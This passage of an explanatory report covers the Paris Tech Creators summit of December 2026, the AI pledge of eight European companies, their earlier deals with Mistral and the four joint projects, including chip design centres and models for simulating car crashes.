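# The Paris Tech Creators summit of December 2026 and the AI pledge of eight European companies

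## What happened at the Tech Creators summit in Paris?

The Tech Creators summit was a meeting of European political leaders and company executives at the Élysée Palace in Paris, the seat of the French presidency, on Wednesday 2 December 2026. Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, and Rob Jetten, the prime minister of the Netherlands, co-chaired it. At the summit, eight European companies pledged to work together on artificial intelligence (AI) projects: the aircraft maker Airbus, the chipmaking equipment supplier ASML, the carmaker BMW, the network equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia, the AI developer Mistral AI, the business software company SAP and the engineering group Siemens. The summit is named after the group these companies form, the Tech Creators.

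The French presidency said in Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) that the summit aimed to scale up European technology as competition speeds up in the rest of the world. Much of the talk around the meeting was about technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain and use key technologies without another state being able to cut off access.

Macron has been president since 2017. His second term ends in the spring of 2027, and the French constitution does not allow a third consecutive one. In June, Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, described him as defending his record on technology with only months left in office. His successor will have to carry out most of whatever France promised in December. Jetten leads the liberal party D66, which came first in the Dutch election of October 2025, and became prime minister in early 2026.

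### From the morning of 2 December to the Grand Palais

At midday on the Wednesday, before any result was public, Euronews' *French President Macron and Dutch PM Jetten host Tech Creators Summit* (2026) described Europe as lagging behind China and the United States in AI, and Paris as having put the subject at the centre of its political week. Macron also received Jetten at the palace for a joint seminar of the two governments (Élysée, *Séminaire gouvernemental franco-néerlandais*, 2026), and ministers from both countries discussed closer cooperation. The seminar produced a joint declaration, which the presidency posted at 16:40 (Élysée, *Joint declaration*, 2026). This declaration is separate from the summit texts that followed in the evening.

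Macron and Jetten had by then appeared before the press. Jetten attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, and the dispute made the news before the summit did. The bill would impose export limits on chip companies in allied countries, including ASML, mainly to reduce sales to China. Jetten called it "extremely unwise", as translated in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, Congress was expected to vote in mid-December.

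The summit followed the seminar. A press photograph of a working session at the Élysée, printed in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, shows three of the company heads: Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of Mistral; Christophe Fouquet of ASML; and Roland Busch of Siemens. The article also names the most prominent political guests: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages the EU budget; Alexander Stubb, president of Finland; and Andrej Plenković, prime minister of Croatia. *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术的消费者* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that representatives of 16 countries, including Germany, Sweden and Italy, and 80 companies attended.

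Von der Leyen told the meeting that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence on others is riskiest. Macron closed the conference by saying that Europeans could win the AI race.

The presidency published two texts on its website that evening. The first, at 19:30, was Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026) (the Paris Call). Five minutes later came Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release about a new research laboratory. The publication times are weak evidence of when anyone agreed to anything. The president's agenda listed a summit dinner at 20:00.

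The discussion of AI continued on Thursday 3 December at the second Adopt AI summit, a separate conference on the use of AI in the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall near the Champs-Élysées. Macron argued there that the speed and scale of adoption would drive Europe's growth.

The two events ran so close together that press coverage has confused them. The pledge, the Paris Call and the research laboratory all date from Wednesday 2 December. The Élysée's texts all carry that date, and Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) puts the pledge on the Wednesday, ahead of Adopt AI. Hürriyet Daily News dates the announcement by Macron and Jetten to 3 December, which is almost certainly a slip, perhaps because the article appeared that day. The caption of its own photograph dates the working session to 2 December.

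Macron's words need the same care, because he made nearly the same point twice. He said at the close of the summit that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, and at the Grand Palais that Europe had no choice but to take part in the AI competition. González (2026), in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*, reported on the leaders at the Tech Creators summit under a headline about winning the race, but the picture above the article showed the Adopt AI hall.

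### Four separate results

Four things came out of the summit, and they differ in who stands behind them:

- Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together on AI projects, which range from computing capacity and chip design to AI models for designing cars and aircraft.
- The Paris Call is a political text, which sets out a shared ambition and the conditions for reaching it and ends in a joint call for action.
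- A wider group of 80 companies presented about 30 further projects, in fields such as AI servers and quantum computing, worth more than 3 billion euros in total.
- The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a plan by seven EU countries, the European Commission and private funders for a non-profit AI research laboratory.

Hürriyet Daily News and the body of 凤凰网's article attach the 3 billion euros to the 30 further projects, but the summary at the top of 凤凰网's article attaches the sum to the projects of the eight companies. The French presidency also estimated that the leading projects could add 150 billion euros a year to Europe's GDP by 2030 to 2035. This is a forecast of output, and nobody has promised to invest that amount. Hürriyet Daily News applies the estimate to the projects of the eight companies, while 凤凰网 applies it to the eight largest projects. These may well be the same projects,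 but the wording leaves room for doubt.

"Launched" also overstates EFAI's status on 2 December. In the press release, the Commission promises to speed up approvals for the legal body that is to house the initiative, so that body did not yet exist. The participating countries were "planning" to provide computing time.

The December Paris Call is also easy to confuse with a text that Macron's office published under nearly the same title less than a month earlier, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. The November text is about keeping advanced AI safe, while the December text is about industry and competitiveness. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the November text and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that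 it lacks means of enforcement. Mistral is the only company involved in both texts.

### The layers from which AI is built

Whether any of this makes Europe stronger depends on which part of the AI supply chain a company works in. JFD's *IA et autonomie européenne* (2026), a French study of how European businesses use AI, describes a chain of data, infrastructure, models, integration and adoption, in which businesses rely on specialised suppliers at every link. Infrastructure, the part outsiders see least, consists of three industries stacked on top of one another. Models and applications sit above them, for five layers in total.

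The bottom layer consists of the machines that make chips. An advanced AI chip has many billions of transistors, which are far too small for any mechanical tool to make, so chip factories print the pattern onto silicon with light. ASML, from the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Factories also need other equipment, such as the machines from Applied Materials, a Californian company, that lay down and remove the thin films of material that make up a chip. Europe is strongest in this layer, which is also the one the MATCH Act targets.

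Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications. The chips that do this best are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for computer graphics. The American company Nvidia dominates GPU design, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of its chips. Germany's Infineon is one of Europe's largest chipmakers, but it mostly sells chips for cars, power supplies and industrial equipment, and it can't replace Nvidia as a supplier of chips for training large models.

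The third layer is the data centre, a building where thousands of these chips work together, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Amazon, the largest American cloud company, rents out data centre capacity worldwide. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, does so on a far smaller scale and is a founding private partner of EFAI. AMD, an American chip designer and Nvidia's main rival, is also a founding private partner, which suggests that it is hard to rely on European companies alone for the second layer.

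The fourth layer is models, the trained programs that produce text, computer code, images or designs. Mistral AI in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco both develop models. The next layer up is applications, the software that people use at work. SAP sells software that companies use for accounts, purchasing and staffing, and the American company Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customers. Both now build AI models into their products. Several of the eight companies care most about industrial AI, applications that help design, make and run physical products such as cars, aircraft, factories and networks.

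The layers depend on companies from different continents. Mistral runs its models on Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines from ASML. A European company can therefore be indispensable at one layer and only a customer at the next, and a European application can depend on foreign suppliers at every layer beneath it. A new data centre in Europe likewise reduces foreign dependence less than it seems to if everything inside it comes from abroad.

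Compute is the processing power, mostly in data centres full of AI chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Running the model, to answer a question or check a design, takes far less compute each time, but with millions of users the total can exceed what training took. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour. One GPU running nonstop for a year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours, and 10,000 of them supply 87.6 million. The unit is crude because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a promise of GPU-hours means little until one knows which chips will supply them.

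A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model can drop out of this class without getting any worse, because others have overtaken it, so a developer who wants to stay in has to keep paying for new and usually larger training runs. In September 2026, three months before the summit, France and the Netherlands called for "targeted European action on frontier AI model development and access" in *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Access is much cheaper than development, but a country that relies on a frontier model somebody else built can use it only for as long as the supplier and the supplier's government allow. Lellouche lists a cut-off of access to Claude Fable in Europe, a model from the American company Anthropic, among the events of a single week in June 2026.

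## Who are the eight companies, and how did they come to act together?

Seven of the eight are listed companies with more than 40,000 employees each. The eighth, Mistral AI, is a start-up that Arthur Mensch and two other French researchers founded in 2023. The table gives approximate revenue and spending on research and development (R&D) in billions of euros for the 2025 financial year, which at Siemens ended in September 2025. Mistral is privately held and publishes no comparable figures.

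| Company | What it makes | Revenue | R&D | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus (France) | Aircraft, helicopters, satellites | 73 | 3 | Applies AI to the design and production of aircraft |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Machines that print chips | 33 | 5 | Supplies the factories that make advanced AI chips |
| BMW (Germany) | Cars and motorcycles | 133 | 8 | Trains AI models on its own engineering data |
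| Ericsson (Sweden) | Mobile network equipment | 21 | 4 | Connects devices and machines to AI systems |
| Mistral AI (France) | AI models and, increasingly, data centres | – | – | Develops models and rents out compute |
| Nokia (Finland) | Mobile, fixed and optical network equipment | 20 | 5 | Links data centres to each other and to users |
| SAP (Germany) | Business software | 37 | 7 | Builds AI into software for accounts, purchasing and staffing |
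| Siemens (Germany) | Factory equipment, trains, industrial software | 79 | 7 | Sells software for designing products, factories and chips |

They are an odd group in some ways. Ericsson and Nokia are direct competitors, and BMW's revenue is about four times ASML's. Mistral is far smaller than any of the others, yet most of the earlier deals among the eight involve it.

### The first deals with Mistral

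ASML made the largest of these deals. In September 2025 it led a funding round of 1.7 billion euros that valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). ASML put in 1.3 billion euros, more than a quarter of its annual R&D spending, and received a stake of about 11%. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which gave ASML an advisory role on strategy and technology but no control. The plan was to use Mistral's models in ASML's machines, research and operations.

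SAP followed two months later, at a European summit in November 2025. Companies there unveiled 18 AI partnerships with a combined investment of one billion euros, according to SpaceDaily. In one, SAP and Mistral agreed to provide "sovereign" services, a label for computing services that keep customers' data and operations out of reach of foreign governments. Siemens took part in another. The French and German governments also announced plans to set up a public-private partnership with Mistral and SAP, Science|Business reported. Such an announcement commits nobody to buy anything, but it presented the two companies as a Franco-German pair a year before the Paris summit.

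Airbus and Siemens had looser early links with Mistral. Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off* describes an alliance of 60 European companies, which all three joined at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but joining so large a group is only weak evidence that they were doing business with each other.

### The appeal of May 2026

The group first appeared under its own name on 5 May 2026, when seven chief executives published a joint opinion piece. ASML (2026) listed the newspapers that ran it, one in each of eight countries, including Les Echos in France, Handelsblatt in Germany and Corriere della Sera in Italy. The signatories were Guillaume Faury of Airbus, Christophe Fouquet of ASML, Börje Ekholm of Ericsson, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Justin Hotard of Nokia, Christian Klein of SAP and Roland Busch of Siemens. No one from BMW signed. Ericsson published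 the full text as *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*.

The seven wrote that Europe was losing competitiveness every day, in a crisis "largely of our own making" that Europeans could therefore overcome. They argued that companies had spent two decades building the digital world and would next apply digital tools to factories, infrastructure and other physical systems. Europe is strong in those industries, so it ought to do well. In their view, it fails to turn its strengths into large businesses because its markets remain fragmented, its rules are complex and often overlap, and subsidised foreign rivals already sell heavily in the EU. They complained that more than three years after ChatGPT, Europe was still debating regulation while others had moved on to AI in physical systems and robots.

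This diagnosis suits the chief executives who made it, because it puts most of the blame on governments and very little on how European companies have invested. They also offered no evidence that regulation has held Europe back more than, say, expensive energy or cautious customers. Their own companies fit the argument awkwardly, since ASML, Airbus and SAP all became world leaders from a European base. The executives could fairly reply that these companies did most of their growing before the EU wrote its current digital rules, and that a company starting today has a harder time. IO+'s *Europe's tech leaders issue warning* (2026) treated the complaint that Europe invents well and scales badly as familiar, but more urgent because of who was making it.

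To show their size, the seven put their combined revenue at 417 billion euros a year and their market value at almost 1.1 trillion. They also claimed over 957,000 jobs, R&D spending of more than 40 billion euros a year and 213,000 patents.

The revenue figure of 417 billion euros is hard to reconcile with the companies' own results. According to the table above, the six listed signatories had revenue of about 263 billion euros in 2025, and Mistral can't account for the other 154 billion. The six spent about 31 billion on R&D. Adding BMW brings the totals to roughly 396 billion and 39 billion, much closer to the claimed figures. The chief executives may have used numbers prepared for a larger group that included a carmaker, but the appeal has no breakdown that would confirm this. Until someone publishes one, the 417 billion is best left out of any argument about how large the original seven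 are.

The group had access to political leaders when it made the appeal. *European tech bosses* (van Gerven, 2026) includes a photograph of von der Leyen with six of the seven chief executives, all except Klein. The appeal praises the Commission's "important first steps" and calls for a dedicated forum where business and political leaders can keep working together. Seven months later, Macron and Jetten held a summit under the group's name, which looks like a first attempt at such a forum.

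### How BMW became the eighth

BMW joined between 5 May and 2 December, when the Élysée listed it as one of the Tech Creators. Its reasons have to be inferred from its activities in that period, and the best clue is a project with Mistral that became public in June.

The project concerns crash tests. Carmakers have long simulated collisions on computers by dividing a car into many small pieces and calculating the forces on each. The method is accurate but slow, which limits how many designs engineers can try. Gosselin (2026), in *Techno décryptée : BMW et l'IA dans les tests d'impact*, reported that BMW had teamed up with Mistral to train AI models on more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from such simulations. A model trained on enough simulations can estimate the result of a new one without doing the whole calculation.

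BMW had also become the first carmaker in Germany to officially replace certain physical impact tests with virtual ones, according to Gosselin. This makes simulation more valuable to BMW, although an authority that accepts a full simulation won't necessarily accept an AI model's estimate of the result. The most likely use for the model is early in design, where engineers could quickly discard weak designs and run the slow simulation only on the rest. BMW is already considering other uses in aerodynamics, robotics and production (Auffray, in *Sur l'IA industrielle, BMW repense l'analyse des crash tests*).

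Mistral was looking for partners like BMW, and in June it was "doubling down on partnerships with European firms", according to ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*. BMW was a well-known customer with a huge store of engineering data. A carmaker also filled an obvious gap in the Tech Creators group, because the May appeal was about AI in physical industries and the car industry is one of Europe's largest. At the summit, BMW was included in a plan for chip design centres with Siemens, Airbus and ASML, Yehaiten (2026) reported in *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens*. None of this explains why the group took in BMW rather than Volkswagen or Mercedes-Benz, but the most plausible reason is BMW's existing contract with Mistral.

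### ASML as investor and customer

Over the summer ASML tied itself more closely to Mistral. On 11 August Mistral announced that five organisations had agreed to buy computing capacity from it, most of which it had not yet built. The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026) names them as ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts.

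The arrangement works as a forward sale. Customers commit money now and get access to compute as Mistral's data centres open. They sign up for around five years and can't leave early. Mistral can show the signed commitments to lenders, while the customers take the risk that the data centres open late or never open.

That risk is considerable. Mistral wants up to 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity across Europe by 2030, with about 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. The first facility of its own, south of Paris, has 44 megawatts. Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly 50 billion dollars, many times what Mistral has raised from investors. Mistral has not disclosed the capacity, price or delivery dates behind the orders, so outsiders can't judge how much of the plan the orders would fund. As The Next Web pointed out, an order from an existing investor is weaker evidence of demand than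 one from a customer that hasn't invested in Mistral.

A month later Mistral raised another 3 billion euros, at a valuation of more than 21 billion including the new money. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up and which has about 5 billion euros, co-led it, according to Stanciuc. ASML took part again, as Nieuws.nl's *Mistral AI nu 21 miljard waard na 3 mrd investering* (2026) reported.

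The new shares make up about 14% of the company, so an investor with 11% who bought none of them would have dropped to around 9.5%. ASML's stake should be somewhat higher. The shares it bought for 1.3 billion euros in 2025 were worth about 2 billion at the new price.

The round also made Mistral's ownership more international. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asked how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors. Foreign shareholders weaken the idea that Europeans alone are paying for Europe's main AI developer, though they don't by themselves give a foreign government power over a company in Paris.

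### What each company stands to gain

Mistral gains the most. It gets money, long-term customers and engineering data that its American competitors would find hard to obtain. Mistral says five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies chose it as an engineering partner in 2026. It can also turn what it learns into products for others. Its new model, Mistral Crash Dynamics, predicts in seconds how a car's structure will deform in a frontal impact. Mistral plans to release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in January 2027. Other carmakers will then be able to run it too, so BMW's advantage would have to come from its own data and its early start.

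ASML's investment has brought it a financial return so far, and a say in how a major AI developer thinks about its technology. ASML also has a long-standing interest in anything that raises demand for advanced chips, and the investment is small next to the sales that depend on that demand. SAP can offer Mistral as a supplier to governments and companies that are nervous about American models. Airbus and BMW want to shorten the years it takes to design a new aircraft or car.

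Siemens sells chip design software, so it would benefit from more chip design in Europe, whoever did it. The Innovator puts Siemens's share of the market for this software at around 13%. Most of that business came from Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017.

The case is less direct for Ericsson and Nokia. Factories and vehicles that use AI need fast, reliable connections, which both companies sell. They would probably gain more from the appeal's call for "trusted technology" if European governments took it as a reason to keep the Chinese supplier Huawei out of their networks.

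None of the partnerships seems to be exclusive. In September 2025, shortly before its deal with Mistral, SAP announced a service with OpenAI for the German public sector. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest a billion dollars in Nokia. The large companies have left themselves free to use American suppliers, which is a reason to be careful about reading the pledge as a turn away from them.

### Who is missing

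The eight companies do not cover the whole AI value chain, although the Élysée says the Tech Creators cover the entire chain in AI and other sectors. ASML is at the bottom layer, Mistral makes models, and most of the others build or use applications. None of the eight makes or sells chips for training large models. Europe's three big chipmakers, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, are not in the group, and they would not fill that gap either.

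The group depends on Mistral for data centres, and Mistral has only begun to build them. The eight include none of Europe's established cloud companies and none of the energy companies that would have to power new data centres. The absence of energy companies may matter more, since power and grid connections are among the main obstacles to building data centres in Europe.

Governments know these companies. France and Germany brought AI executives together one January at the French embassy's residence in Berlin. According to a list from the Direction générale du Trésor, the French treasury, the participants included the cloud companies OVHcloud, Scaleway and Schwarz IT, the energy company E.ON, and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric. SAP and Siemens also attended.

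All eight companies are based in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden or Finland. None comes from southern or eastern Europe, even though the seven placed their appeal in newspapers in Spain, Italy and Poland. Airbus is a partial exception because it has large factories in Spain and the Spanish state owns shares in it.

The companies have offered only one criterion for membership, writing in the May appeal that they "share the same value chain and scaling challenges". Many others could say the same, including ASM International, a Dutch company that The Innovator credits with roughly 55% of the market for machines that deposit chip materials one layer of atoms at a time, and EV Group in Austria, with 56% of the market for machines that bond silicon wafers together. It makes more sense to see the eight as large companies whose chief executives were already working together, several of them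 through Mistral. Some of the missing industries may be represented among the 80 companies that presented their own projects at the summit.

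## What did the eight companies agree to do?

The Élysée described four joint projects at the summit, each in about a sentence. They involve different combinations of Airbus, ASML, BMW, Mistral and Siemens. Hürriyet Daily News and Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*, a Romanian version of a report by the French news agency AFP, both list all four. Neither article gives a budget, site, start date or contract for any of them, and neither mentions a project for SAP, Ericsson or Nokia. The best clues to what the companies might build are their earlier deals with each other and how such projects normally proceed.

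### Computing capacity

Mistral and ASML agreed to develop computing capacity in Europe that the Élysée says will "power cutting-edge AI models and anchor critical AI infrastructures". In practice that means GPU clusters, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) defines as many GPUs networked across servers. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so during training thousands of GPUs each do part of the calculation and constantly swap results. If the network is slow, these expensive chips sit idle.

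ASML needs a lot of compute, though it doesn't build data centres. The features on an advanced chip are so small that light blurs them, so engineers have to distort the master pattern in advance to make the blurred result come out right. ASML sells software that calculates these distortions, and the calculation for a single chip can run for days on thousands of processors.

ASML is also a customer. In the forward sale of August 2026, it bought what Mistral calls European Compute Units. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) presents these as a way to pool long-term demand, which helps determine what capacity Mistral builds, where, and for whom. Customers can spend their units on any of Mistral's computing products, for example by renting GPUs for their own software one year and paying for access to ready-made models the next.

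The Élysée's sentence could mean that the December project is this same purchase under a new name, an extension of it, or something different, such as a data centre the two companies own together. An extension seems the most likely, since ASML had signed up for about five years only four months earlier and has no obvious reason to go into the data centre business.

Mistral already has a 44-megawatt facility south of Paris, which carries a loan of 830 million dollars, according to The Next Web. At Arthur Mensch's price of roughly 50 billion dollars a gigawatt, a site that size would cost about 2.2 billion, so the loan would cover a little over a third. If each advanced GPU needs 2 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site could power about 15,000 to 22,000 of them. The Next Web also lists a 40-megawatt cluster in the Paris region. Counted in full, the two sites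 give Mistral 84 megawatts, less than half of the 200 it wants by the end of 2027. Microsoft has agreed to fund some of the Nvidia chips for Mistral's European sites.

Mistral has discussed a far larger campus of 1.4 gigawatts near Paris, with a possible start in 2028. Its partners on the project are the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX and Nvidia. ASML is not among them, so there is no good reason to count the campus as part of the pledge.

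### Chip design centres

BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML committed to creating large chip design centres for "developing high-performance semiconductors" to run AI in cars, aircraft and robots. The Élysée did not say how many centres there would be.

Engineers at a chip design centre work on computers to produce a file that describes a chip. They start with a specification of what the chip must calculate, how fast, and on how much power. They then choose the chip's blocks, such as processor cores, memory and circuits for the multiplications in AI models, and often license some of them from other companies. They describe the circuits in a language that looks like program code, and they simulate the design on huge numbers of test cases because nobody can rewire a finished chip. Software then works out where to put each of the billions of transistors and how to route the wiring between them. Finally,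 the team checks the design's heat and timing, makes sure it follows the factory's rules, and sends off the file.

A factory then turns the design file into master patterns and builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, which takes months. Nvidia designs chips and TSMC makes them. Designing one of the most advanced chips can cost several hundred million euros, while a factory that can make it costs more than 20 billion. Because design costs so much less, a carmaker can do it. Tesla has designed its own driver-assistance chips since the late 2010s and pays others to make them. A design is tied to a particular factory's production process, so moving it to another factory means redoing much of the work. The four companies would still need someone to make their chips, most likely TSMC for the most advanced ones.

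There is a decent economic case for sharing the centres. Suppose a chip design costs 400 million euros. BMW sells about 2.5 million cars a year, so with one chip per car over four years, the design adds 40 euros to the cost of each chip. Airbus delivers about 800 aircraft a year, so with ten chips per aircraft over the same period, the design adds 12,500 euros. Airbus could hardly justify an advanced chip of its own, but it might well adapt one that the car industry had mostly paid for. The adaptation would take work, because cosmic radiation is stronger at cruising altitude and flips bits in memory more often, and aviation authorities want to see how a system behaves when that happens.

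It is less clear that these are the right four companies. Siemens sells the design software, BMW and Airbus know what they need the chips to do, and ASML knows what factories can print, but none of them is known for designing high-performance processors. That experience is scarce and important. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got the design right the first time. Europe's big chipmakers are outside the group, so the centres would have to hire engineers away from them or bring those companies in as partners.

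BMW and Siemens have at least made a start by joining a research programme on modular car chips at imec, a Belgian research centre, in 2024. A modular processor combines several small chips in one package, so that companies can share some of the chips and develop only the rest themselves. A design centre for three industries would probably take the same approach.

### A low-emission aircraft

Airbus and Mistral are to use AI in the "design, certification and production" of the next generation of low-emission aircraft, according to Income Magazine.

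Design engineers want fast estimates of airflow and structural loads, and a model can learn to make them from earlier simulations, much as it can for car crashes. In production, AI can check inspection images for flaws or help plan the order of work.

To certify a new aircraft, Airbus has to show the EU's aviation safety agency, through tests, calculations and inspections, that it meets every applicable requirement. The wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the highest load that engineers expect in service. A language model could help to trace which test supports which requirement, and to find documents that contradict each other. This work would suit Mistral well, since language models are its main business. People would need to supervise the model closely, because language models sometimes make things up, and an invented test result in a certification file would be a serious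 problem.

The Élysée did not name the aircraft. The most likely candidate is the successor to the A320 family, which Airbus wants to bring into service in the second half of the 2030s and which is meant to use 20 to 30% less fuel. The Élysée's estimate of 150 billion euros a year covers 2030 to 2035. Most or all sales of the aircraft would come after that period, although Airbus could save on engineering before then.

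Airbus and Mistral already had a contract, but apparently for other work. *French AI startup Mistral announces deals with BMW, Airbus* (Mukherjee, 2026), a news summary of a few lines, describes a five-year partnership from May 2026 that covers defence, space and helicopters. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and chief technology officer, said that the two companies would "accelerate innovation, contribute to improve flight safety" (Quartz, 2026), which is too vague to show what the work would involve. If Mukherjee's summary is complete, work on airliners would be new.

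### Models for designing and testing cars

BMW, Mistral and Siemens agreed to develop AI models for "vehicle design, testing and safety simulations". This project is the furthest along of the four, because BMW and Mistral have been working on crash simulation since May. BMW Group wants to build what it calls Large Industry Models, which are trained on engineering and simulation data from one industry instead of on general text and images.

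Siemens is the new partner. It sells simulation software to carmakers, and in 2025 it bought Altair, an American company whose products include a crash simulator. Siemens could build the trained models into tools that engineers already use, and could then also sell them to BMW's competitors. The three will therefore have to settle who owns a model trained on BMW's data, and they have not published an answer.

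A conventional crash simulation is slow mainly because it moves forward in tiny time steps. The simulated car is divided into small pieces, and each step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest piece, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres a second, so it crosses a piece 5 millimetres wide in a millionth of a second. A crash lasts about a tenth of a second, which makes 100,000 steps, and with perhaps ten million pieces the program does about a trillion updates. If engineers halve the width of the pieces in the sheet metal, they get four times as many pieces and twice as many steps, so the work grows eightfold.

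A trained model skips most of these steps. Its developers start with finished simulations. For each one, they give the model the shape of the car, the materials, the thickness of each part and the speed of impact, and the model predicts how each point on the structure will move. They compare the prediction with the simulated result, adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, and repeat this across the archive. They keep back some simulations to check whether the model's predictions are accurate for cars it wasn't trained on.

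BMW has plenty of data for this. According to Quartz, it runs thousands of virtual crashes a week. Its archive is more than a petabyte, which would be over 100,000 crashes if each took up 10 gigabytes.

An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates how much time this could save. Suppose engineers want the lightest front structure that still protects the people inside, and have 10,000 combinations of steel thickness to choose from. If a full simulation takes 12 hours on one group of processors, simulating every combination would take 120,000 hours, or almost 14 years. A trained model that takes five seconds per combination would evaluate them all in about 14 hours. The engineers could then run full simulations of the best 30, which would take another 360 hours on one group of processors, or a day and a half on ten.

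That works out to a 300-fold saving, which overstates the benefit for two reasons. First, the model needs training data, and without an archive, the 1,000 new simulations would take 12,000 hours, which cuts the saving to about tenfold. Second, no carmaker would have simulated all 10,000 combinations, because experienced engineers would have picked a few hundred. The computing bill therefore may not fall much. The main benefit is that engineers can search more widely and perhaps find a design they would have missed.

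The model can also make errors, some of which are hard to spot. It is least reliable on cars that differ from those in the archive. If it was trained mostly on front-engine cars, it has little basis for predicting how an electric car with an empty front compartment will crumple, but it will still produce an equally detailed picture.

Buckling is also hard to predict, because a thin steel beam under pressure may fold inwards or outwards, and a tiny difference in thickness can decide which. A model trained to keep its average error low may predict a shape halfway between the two, which no real beam would take.

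The search makes matters worse because engineers who pick the best of 10,000 predictions tend to pick designs whose performance the model overestimated. Full simulations of the finalists will catch most of these, but they won't recover a good design that the model wrongly rejected. The model also learns the mistakes in the simulations it is trained on, which only a physical test can reveal.

The same methods work for airflow, but published results should be treated with some caution. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on machine learning for the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared their model with a weak conventional method. Much of the reported speed-up would shrink in a comparison with a good conventional program. BMW's models may still perform well, but a carmaker should test them against its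 best existing software.

BMW's own claims are fairly modest. In BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations*, its chief information officer, Franz Decker, describes a specialised AI that "supports complex development tasks".

### SAP, Ericsson and Nokia

Hürriyet Daily News and Income Magazine do not list these three companies as part of any joint project, but they may still be involved in one. The Chinese news site Phoenix counted eight large projects, twice as many as the other reports describe, though it may have confused the number of projects with the number of companies.

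All three had relevant deals before the summit. In May, SAP's *Ericsson Scales AI Across the Enterprise with a Business Data Fabric* (2026) announced that Ericsson would use SAP's Business Data Cloud to connect data from across the company. AI tools work badly when sales, purchasing and staffing data are in separate systems with different names for the same thing, and a common layer fixes some of these problems. Ericsson will use the Business Data Cloud with Joule, SAP's AI assistant. This is an ordinary software sale between two of the eight companies, and it would have gone ahead without the summit.

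SAP (2025) announced its partnership with Mistral alongside agreements with Capgemini and with Bleu, a French company that offers Microsoft's cloud services under French control.

Two weeks before the summit, Nokia teamed up with the Nordic telecoms operator Telia and others to take part in Europe's plans for AI gigafactories, very large AI data centres that the EU and its member states would help to pay for (Le Maistre, 2026, *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*). Nokia sells networking equipment for data centres, so it would fit easily into the computing project of Mistral and ASML. But its alliance with Telia suggests that it has a different data centre in mind, possibly one that would compete with Mistral for customers.

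Ericsson is the hardest company to match to a project, because none of the four depends on a new kind of mobile network. Ericsson, Nokia and SAP may have joined mainly to support the group's requests to governments.

### The 30 projects of the 80 companies

The four joint projects have no stated price, but the longer list totals just over 3 billion euros, or about 100 million per project and a little under 40 million per company. According to Income Magazine, the companies are both large and small. The amounts probably vary widely, since a quantum computing start-up and a maker of AI servers need very different sums.

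"Worth" is vague here, because the 3 billion could be money the companies have set aside, the full cost of projects that still need investors, or a total that includes subsidies they hope to get. The reports don't give a period either, so the amount per year is unknown. They also don't list the companies, so outsiders can't check whether some of the projects were already under way. That matters because companies tend to use summits for announcements they would have made anyway.

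By comparison, Mistral alone raised 3 billion euros in September. At Mensch's price, the same sum would pay for about 65 megawatts of data centre capacity. Spread over 30 projects, it could help small companies a lot, but it won't by itself give Europe much more compute.

### What binds the companies

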